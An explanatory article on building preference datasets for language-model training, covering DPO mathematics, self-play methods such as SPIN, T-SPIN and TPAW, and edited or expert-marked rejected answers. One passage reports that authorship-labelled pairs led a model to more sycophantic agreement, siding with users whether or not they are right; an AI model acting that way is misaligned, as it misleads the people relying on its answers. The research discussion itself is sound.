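# Building preference datasets from gold answers and sampled completions, or from AI judge rankings

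## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the training that uses them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers of large language models use these datasets late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and, usually, to answer questions as an assistant would. Preference training then raises the probability of answers like the better ones and lowers the probability of answers like the worse ones.

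The labels originally came from people whom developers paid to compare answers. Many datasets now use no human comparisons. A developer who already has good answers can pair each one with an answer the model has generated and label the generated one as worse. A developer who has only prompts can have the model generate several answers, then use a stronger model or a fixed rule to rank them. Both methods produce files in the same format, and the same training code runs on both, but the datasets differ in where their errors come from and in what the model learns from them.

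### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The product is tiny for any answer of normal length, so people work with its logarithm. A log-probability of −40 is not unusual for a couple of sentences.

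Demonstration data is a set of prompts, each with a gold answer, meaning an answer that the developer assumes to be good. The writer is typically a human expert, though Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also allow for a large and well-trained model in that role. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

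$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset, which amounts to raising the probability of each gold answer token by token. It is imitation in a fairly exact sense, since the minimum lies where the model's distribution of answers is as close as possible to the expert's. The quantities of data can be modest. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

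SFT uses no information about bad answers. At each position, the loss depends only on the probability of the gold token. Other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at one, and the loss does not distinguish between a harmless synonym and a blunder. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed the effect in *ORPO* with a small experiment. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers from a dataset of human comparisons, and tracked the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Both rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset, but the result is unsurprising because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a register and much of their wording, and SFT makes all of these more likely.

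Another reason to go on to preference training is that people generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Imitating gold answers also gives a model no signal that would take it past them, whereas a comparison between two of its own answers can reward something that no demonstrator wrote. SFT lacks the downward push on rejected answers that *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls a "negative gradient".

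### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (w for "win") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "lose"). Pairs often come from longer rankings. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine model outputs per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

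Their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a label is better understood as one noisy vote than as a fact about the answers. The usual way to model this is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

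The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward.

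### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning in this setting maximises reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

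$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every conceivable answer, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of the reward is

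$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the implicit reward of an answer: $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised (or, if negative, lowered) its log-probability since the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$ The constant $\beta$ sets how expensive it is to move away from the reference. With a small $\beta$, the log-probabilities have to shift a long way before the implicit rewards differ by much, so the model drifts further.

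Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the model gives the chosen answer −40 and the rejected one −41.

- Implicit reward of the chosen answer: 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2
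- Implicit reward of the rejected answer: 0.1 × (−41 + 38) = −0.3
- Difference: 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622
- Loss: −log 0.622 = 0.474

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma$(rejected reward − chosen reward). That weight was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38, so pairs the model already orders correctly contribute progressively less to the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

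The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −45 and the rejected answer's to −46, the implicit rewards would be −0.3 and −0.8, and the loss would again be 0.474, even though the chosen answer had become less probable than before training. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and DPO has no term that prevents it.

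DPO is no longer the default choice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes a DPO stage after SFT. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent open recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning with an openly available reward model, so the model learns from scores on its current answers rather than from a fixed set of pairs. Reward models are also trained on preference pairs, though, so labeling errors can still affect the final model.

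### Sampling temperature

Both ways of building pairs need completions, that is, answers sampled from a model. The developer controls their variety with the sampling temperature $T$. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

Equivalently, it raises each ordinary probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

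| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.517 | 0.326 | 0.157 |

These small differences compound. Over ten such steps, the chance of drawing the least likely token at least once is about 20% at temperature 0.5, 65% at 1 and 82% at 1.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top token, so a developer who asked for four completions would get the same one four times.

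Temperature can therefore affect which answers are available to label. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 solutions per problem at each of a dozen temperatures up to 1.2. Average accuracy barely changed across temperatures, but on hard problems temperature could determine whether any solution was correct. For one competition problem, a 4-billion-parameter model produced two correct solutions at 0.7 and none at 0.9. The best temperature differed from problem to problem.

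### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. Text is on-policy if that model generated it, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it. In a typical on-policy set-up, from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), the current model samples two answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and a separate preference model picks the winner. Each update changes the model slightly, so earlier completions gradually become off-policy, and some developers sample new ones between rounds of training.

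Papers define "on-policy" differently. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, so a human-written answer could qualify. It also argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen answer that the reference model would practically never produce, because the answer's implicit reward diverges and the gradient vanishes. That claim seems too strong, because at the first update the trained model equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and each pair has a weight of one half, however improbable its text.

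When a preference pair combines a gold answer with a completion from the model in training, the completion is on-policy, but the gold answer is off-policy under the stricter definition. When a judge ranks several completions from that model, both sides of every pair are on-policy.

### One prompt, five answers

An invented example prompt is "A jacket costs €40 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" The demonstration data contains a gold answer to it, and the model being trained has produced four completions.

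| | Answer | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | €50. The sale price is 80% of the original, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. | Good |
| A | €48. 20% of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 48. | Wrong |
| B | The price before, minus 20% of the price before, is 40, so 0.8 of the price before is 40, so the price before is 40 divided by 0.8, which is 50, so it was €50. | Correct but clumsy |
| C | The original price was €50. €40 is four fifths of it, so one fifth is €10 and five fifths are €50. | As good as the gold answer |
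| D | €50. The 20% came off the original price, so €40 is 80% of it, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Check: 20% of 50 is 10, and 50 − 10 = 40. Adding 20% to €40 would give €48, which is a common mistake. | Better than the gold answer |

A developer who pairs the gold answer with each of four samples, A to D, marks the gold answer as chosen every time. The pairs with A and B are right. C is as good as the gold answer, so the pair records a clear preference where Bradley-Terry would give each answer an equal chance of being preferred. D, which checks its result, is better than the gold answer, so that pair is backwards and DPO will train the model away from checking its result. The pairs with C and D are both false rejections, meaning that the rejected answer is at least as good as the chosen one.

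A developer who ranks completions with a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) does not use the gold answer. A judge that ranks the four completions correctly puts them in the order D, C, B, A, which gives six pairs: D over C, D over B, D over A, C over B, C over A and B over A. The developer may keep all six or only the one with the largest gap in rank, D over A. If the judge mistakenly puts B above C because it rewards length, one of the six pairs is backwards.

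### Authorship and assessment

Gold-versus-sample pairs are labeled by who wrote the text. The dataset lists C and D as rejected because the model generated them, and nobody reads them first. The labels in judge-ranked pairs come from an assessment of the text, and authorship is not officially a criterion.

Labels by authorship take little work to produce, and they are mostly right while the model is clearly worse than its demonstrators. They become less accurate as the model improves, because more completions reach the level of C and D while the gold answers stay the same. Labeling by assessment avoids this problem, but it requires at least one judge call per prompt, and the judge's biases may cause errors that are all in the same direction.

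Developers label preference pairs both by who wrote each answer and by a judge's ranking. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) pairs reference text with model-generated text for its generation task, and a method called SPIN does the same with new samples in every round. The DPO data of OLMo 3 mixes the two kinds of label, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In 125,000 of its pairs, the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a sibling with 0.6 billion. These labels depend on which model wrote the answer, and neither answer is a human demonstration. A GPT model judged the answers in another 125,000 pairs. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on each part separately, the pairs labelled by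 authorship led to more sycophantic agreement (siding with users whether or not they are right) than the judged pairs did. The labelling method may not be the whole cause, since the two parts may also differ in which models wrote the answers.

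## Pairing a gold answer with a sampled completion

Demonstration data supplies the prompt and the chosen answer of each pair. The rejected answer can come from the model itself, sampled after SFT.

### The procedure

1. Take the prompts from the demonstration data, in the template that SFT used.
2. Sample a completion for each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Store each prompt with its gold answer as chosen and the completion as rejected.
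4. Train a copy of the SFT model on these pairs with DPO, with the SFT model as the reference.
5. Sample new completions from the trained model, put them in place of the old rejected answers, and train again with the new model as the reference.

A developer can also stop after step 4 and treat the pairs as an ordinary fixed dataset.

Step 2 leaves open how many completions to sample and which prompts to use. Sampling four completions per prompt produces four pairs with the same chosen answer, but takes four times the sampling compute. The model has usually already trained on the gold answers, and after many epochs of SFT (an epoch is one pass through the data), it may reproduce some of them almost word for word. When it does, the two halves of the DPO gradient nearly cancel, and the pair has little effect. A developer can keep some demonstrations out of SFT and build the pairs from those,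 but SFT then has less data.

### Self-Play Fine-Tuning

The best-known version of this procedure is Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, present as a game between two generations of one model. The older generation writes answers, and the newer one learns to tell them from gold answers. The newer one then becomes the writer for the next round. In their Algorithm 1, round $t$ samples one completion $y'_i$ from the current model $\pi_{\theta_t}$ for every prompt $x_i$ with gold answer $y_i$, and then solves

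$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y'_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The function $\ell$ can be any convex decreasing loss with a negative slope at zero. Chen and colleagues used $\ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$, which equals $-\log \sigma(u)$. This choice makes the formula the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ as $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference.

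The SPIN experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. The paper calls its gold answers human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat. SPIN doesn't need a stronger model to compare answers, but this experiment used demonstrations that a stronger model had written.

The researchers drew 50,000 prompts from this dataset, using only the first exchange of each conversation, and sampled one completion for each. They trained for two epochs per round. From the second round on, they used 100,000 pairs, half with new completions and half from the previous round. Their list of hyperparameters doesn't include a sampling temperature.

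One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The gold answer includes a disclaimer about lacking access to current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The SFT model's completion gives figures of 55% for driving, 23% for public transport, 12% for cycling and 10% for walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect the model made up. After one round of training, the model opened with a disclaimer like the gold answer's and gave no percentages. On a similar question about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds opened with the same kind of disclaimer, but then cited a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a 2019 PwC report. The model had learned to give the disclaimer more reliably than to leave out specific figures, though two examples can't show how common this was.

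The researchers measured progress by the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks and by the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of ten. Round 1 in the table is round 0 in the paper, and so on.

| | Leaderboard average | Gain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
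| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | – |

Two of the six benchmarks account for over three quarters of the leaderboard gain. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. This pattern makes sense if the model was learning how to present an answer and when to hold back, since general chat data contains little new mathematics.

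The gains shrink with every round, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model approaching a limit. Their settings also contributed, because they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one, which penalizes any movement away from the reference far more heavily. A gain of 0.19 under those conditions is weak evidence of how much room was left. Their theory does predict a limit, since they prove that training settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the gold answers.

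More training on the old data did not produce the same gains. One further epoch of ordinary SFT lowered the leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. Further epochs on the first round's pairs helped a little after the second epoch, but the score then levelled off below what the second round reached. The researchers conclude that iteration is necessary. But the second round used new completions, twice as many pairs and a new reference model, so the experiment supports repeating the whole procedure but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from fresh samples.

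On a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, sampling 50,000 completions took 1.45 hours in each round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 in each later one. All four rounds took about 36 hours, including less than six for sampling, and nobody had to pay annotators or a judge.

### Instability in later rounds

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe SPIN's performance as unstable. They also point out that Algorithm 1 takes rejected answers only from the latest model, while the official code takes half of them from the model before it. (Chen and colleagues do mention in their experimental set-up that they include pairs from the previous round.) Alami and colleagues tested the difference on Gemma 2B, a smaller model, and concluded that SPIN needs the mixture. In their tests, drawing rejected answers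 equally from all previous models looked promising from the third iteration, and adding a penalty for distance from the original model helped on some tasks.

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability to the shrinking gap between gold answers and samples. If the two texts in a pair are identical, their implicit rewards cancel, and the loss is 0.693 for every possible model. But a constant loss has no gradient, so on its own it would leave the model unchanged. The damage more likely begins a little earlier, when samples are about as good as the gold answers and differ from them only in incidental ways. Each pair still changes the model, but the changes are no longer in a consistent direction.

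Their second complaint concerns the reference model. Suppose training raises a gold answer's log-probability from −42 to −41 and lowers the sample's from −38 to −39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the pair counts as correctly ordered, but the model is still more likely to write the sample. Wang and colleagues found that in nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second round, the gold answer had the higher reward but the sample had the higher probability.

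Their method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and adds a third answer $y_0$, which the initial model wrote before any self-play. With the default settings, the loss for gold answer $y$ and current sample $y'$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big) - 0.1 \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

The first term compares the gold answer with the current sample, as before, and the second ranks the current sample above the old one. When the first comparison provides little training signal, the second still provides some. In the first round, $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, so the researchers omit the second term.

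They ran SPIN and T-SPIN for five rounds from the same Zephyr model, again with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. The starting model averaged 38.56.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the old sample | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

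SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. The method in the middle row, which uses no reference model or third answer, ends about a point above SPIN. Adding the old samples raises the score by another 1.7 points. Most of T-SPIN's gain over the starting model comes from GSM8K and from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SPIN. Wang and colleagues describe 50,000 sampled answers per round, all from the latest model, so their SPIN apparently lacked the carried-over pairs that Alami and colleagues found necessary. They also report that T-SPIN matches SFT with a quarter of the annotated data, based on a score of 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000 dialogues. This claim is weaker for the Zephyr runs, because the starting model had already been through SFT on the full dataset. T-SPIN needs little extra compute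 or memory, because it samples the old answers only once and has no reference model, which frees memory for the third answer.

The second term also relies on the untested assumption that the current model writes better answers than the initial one did. If a round of training makes the model worse, this term will reinforce the decline.

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on likelihood displacement. In its runs without a countermeasure, the implicit reward of the gold answers was negative and kept falling, so the model was becoming less likely to write the answers it was supposed to imitate.

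Their method, TPAW, makes three changes:

- It keeps the rejected answers from the three most recent models, so each prompt has up to three pairs.
- It scores every pair against each of those three models as a reference, and gives the most weight to the reference against which the pair has the smallest margin.
- When training has lowered a gold answer's log-probability below the reference model's, it multiplies that answer's implicit reward by six. This makes the upward pull on the gold answer stronger until its probability recovers.

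With the third change in place, the gold answers' reward rose during training and settled above zero.

The benchmark results depend on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the six-benchmark leaderboard average was 63.93 after SFT. SPIN raised it to 64.82 in the first round and 64.88 by the fourth, while TPAW peaked at 66.14 in the third. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best averages were 57.61 for SPIN and 57.76 for TPAW, too close to show which method is better. The gap was wider when Li and colleagues used the GSM8K training solutions as gold answers for the Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 51.25 to 54.59 with SPIN and 56.94 with TPAW after four rounds. They suggest that the model's own solutions were further from the gold ones on GSM8K, which left more to learn.

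TPAW takes more compute per round than SPIN because it trains on up to three times as many pairs as there are prompts and needs log-probabilities from up to three old models for each. Adding a fourth old model made the results slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the poorer quality of early answers. Both 2026 methods depend on old samples to stabilize training, but samples that are too old are so easy to tell from gold answers that they stop being useful.

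### Other sources of rejected answers

The rejected answer does not have to come from the current model. Other sources differ in how much effort they take and in the conditions the rejected text must meet to make a good pair.

| Rejected answer | Cost beyond the gold answers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the current model | One completion per prompt in every round | It is worse than the gold answer, even after several rounds of training |
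| Sample from a weaker model | One cheap completion per prompt, once | It is worse, and its faults are ones the trained model shares |
| Sample from an earlier checkpoint | Storage for old samples | Training has improved the model since then |
| Gold answer with an error edited in | One call to an editing model per gold answer | The edit makes the answer wrong, in a way the trained model might go wrong |
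| Model answer that an expert has marked unacceptable | Expert time for every answer | The experts apply the same standard |

A weaker model is convenient because the developer can generate its answers once and reuse them for every training run. False rejections are also rarer, since a small model seldom matches a good demonstrator. But the rejected text is off-policy. On the jacket problem from the first section, a very small model might confuse the discount with the price and answer €20. If the model in training would never do that, training on the pair makes an already very unlikely answer less likely without correcting the mistakes the model does make. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on improbable rejected answers also reduced the probability of the chosen ones.

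Answers from earlier checkpoints fall between the two, since they are close to on-policy but probably somewhat worse than current ones. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used them in DITTO, a method it introduced for people who can offer fewer than ten demonstrations, such as a few of their own emails. DITTO first fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations and then samples from it repeatedly as training goes on. It prefers the gold answer to every sample, old or new, and, much like T-SPIN's second term, it also prefers samples from later checkpoints to samples from earlier ones. Those extra comparisons contain no gold answer, so a handful of demonstrations can yield many pairs. Averaged over benchmarks and a study with 16 users, DITTO's win rate was 19 percentage points above those of SFT, prompting with examples and other self-play methods. The method suits this setting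 unusually well because a general-purpose model hardly ever writes like one particular person by chance, so almost any sample can safely serve as the rejected answer.

A developer can also make the rejected answer by adding errors to the gold one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, describes this method for the versions that accept images. Meta's researchers prompted a language model to put small but meaningful errors into SFT answers, for instance by changing an object or making a calculation wrong, and paired each altered answer with the original. For the jacket problem, the gold answer "€50. The sale price is 80% of the original, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50" might become "€48. The sale price is 80% of the original, and 40 × 1.2 = 48."

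The two texts now match in length, tone and layout, and differ only in the error. That makes the label more reliable than one based on authorship alone, provided the editing model introduced an error. If it only reworded the answer, or corrected a mistake in it, the edited version is wrongly labeled as rejected. However, Li and colleagues cite studies that link likelihood displacement to pairs with very similar answers, and the answers in edited pairs are more alike than those in almost any other kind. The model in training also might not make the error that the editor chose.

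### Rejections marked by experts

Experts can decide which model answers to reject, but this takes much more work. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a set of principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven specialists, working in three teams, spent about a year on the data. They wrote questions on subjects ranging from theology to medicine and economics, and for each question they saw answers from three language models side by side in random order. One model was a commercial frontier model. The other two ran locally, and one of them was the model the researchers intended to align.

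The specialists marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They discarded a question if all its answers were satisfactory. Otherwise, they produced a good answer by writing one, revising a model's answer or adapting outside material. Every answer marked unacceptable became a rejected answer to that question. The researchers left 303 questions from their SFT data out of the preference data because the specialists had marked none of the answers unacceptable. SPIN would still have paired the good answer to each of those questions with a sampled completion.

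The result was 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions. Most questions have one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. The accepted answer was expert-authored in 4,899 pairs (91%), a category that can include lightly edited model text, and came from a model in the rest. Collecting the rejections took no separate round of annotation, because the specialists already had to read the model answers to find questions that the models handled badly. Most of the expense was the specialists' time, and a developer who already had gold answers would still have to pay someone to read each sample.

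To test the data, Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, one without the new datasets, one with the new demonstrations, and one with both the demonstrations and the pairs. The three team leaders then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model with the new demonstrations to the one without in 51.3% of judgments, against 14.4% the other way. Adding the pairs made much less difference. The team leaders preferred the model with both datasets to the one with only the demonstrations in 28.0% of judgments, against 20.9% the other way, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

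This was a weak test of the pairs, which made up less than 3% of the roughly 195,000 preference pairs in that training run. The three judges agreed with one another on this comparison only slightly more often than chance. Many of the rejected answers came from models other than the one being trained. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from carefully chosen rejections. It also had no version with unchecked samples from the same model, so it can't show whether having specialists read the samples improved on SPIN's automatic labels.

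## What gold-versus-sample pairs train the model towards

DPO compares two answers at a time, but training on a whole dataset has a target, which is the distribution of answers at which the loss is lowest. For gold-versus-sample pairs, under one particular setting, the target is the distribution of the gold answers, but $\beta$ and the sampling temperature can both move it far from that distribution.

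### The DPO optimum

For a single prompt, let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen answers come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove in their Theorem 4.3 that if the two answers in each pair are independent draws, the lowest DPO loss belongs to

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

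Their proof sets a functional derivative to zero, but counting pairs leads to the same place. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The odds that $a$ wins are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

The loss on these pairs is lowest when the odds that the model predicts, $e^{\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)}$, match the odds in the data. They match for every pair of answers if the implicit reward $\hat r(y)$ equals $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward and solving for the model's probability gives the theorem. According to the paper's Proposition 4.2, DPO raises an answer's probability during training while the answer wins more often than the model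 predicts, and lowers it while the answer wins less often.

In gold-versus-sample data, $\pi_w$ is the gold distribution. If the samples come from the reference model at temperature 1, then $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\text{gold}}^{\,1/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 - 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the reference model cancels out and the target is the gold distribution. SFT has the same target, so with these settings the rejected answers do not change what the model is trained towards.

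Proposition 4.4 in the same paper shows that the optimum is also what reinforcement learning would produce if the reward for an answer were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. For gold-versus-sample pairs, that reward measures how much more likely the gold writer is than the model to give that answer. Quality therefore affects the reward only where it differs between the gold answers and the model's. Suppose that 60% of the gold answers to questions about local statistics open with a disclaimer, and only 5% of the model's answers do. Opening with a disclaimer then adds $\log 12$, or about 2.5, to the reward. A correct unit conversion that both include equally often adds nothing.

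### The effect of β

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long. The gold writers answer A 60% of the time, and the reference model answers A 50% of the time. The odds of A under the target are then $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Target probability of A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |

The usual description of $\beta$, as the price of moving away from the reference model, doesn't quite explain the last row. A low price should let the model get all the way to 60%, not take it far past. The overshoot occurs because the rejected answers also come from the reference model, so the data themselves push the model away from it. In this case the objective of Proposition 4.4 amounts to minimising

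$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{gold}}) - (1 - \beta)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. At $\beta = 0.1$ the model gets a bonus of 0.9 for each unit of divergence from the reference. Pan and colleagues report that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, which is well inside the range where the target exaggerates differences.

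Exaggeration can be useful. If A is correct and B is wrong, a model that answers A 98% of the time is better than its demonstrators. But if the reference model already answers A 70% of the time, A is more common among the rejected answers than among the chosen ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target probability of A then falls to 2.7%, which is worse than both the reference model and the demonstrators. This can happen because the pairs only contain information about whether the demonstrators or the reference model give an answer more often, not about whether it is correct.

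### Repeated rounds

SPIN, the self-play method from the previous section, uses the last round's model as both the sampler and the reference. For the logistic loss, Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues gives the best possible model in the next round as

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t \left(\frac{p_{\text{gold}}}{p_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

which is the formula above with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters can represent this distribution, and that training finds the global minimum.

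Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes when the rounds of training stop changing the model. If the model already matches the gold distribution, no change of parameters can lower the loss. Gold answers and samples then come from the same distribution, so the average margin between them is zero for any new model. Because the loss is convex, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at a margin of zero. If the model does not match the gold distribution, training will still change it for some $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process stops at the gold distribution, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits the model's performance. They leave targets that change over time to future work.

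However, the theorem guarantees only that the model moves, and only for a suitable $\lambda$. Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 shows whether it arrives:

$$\log \frac{p_{t+1}}{p_{\text{gold}}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) \log \frac{p_t}{p_{\text{gold}}} + \text{constant}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the gap closes in one round, and with $\lambda = 5$ it shrinks by a fifth each time. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the factor is −1, so the model jumps back and forth across the gold distribution forever. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is −9, so in the example with gold answers at 60% and a model starting at 50%, the probability of A would rise to 98.3% in the first round and fall to practically zero in the second.

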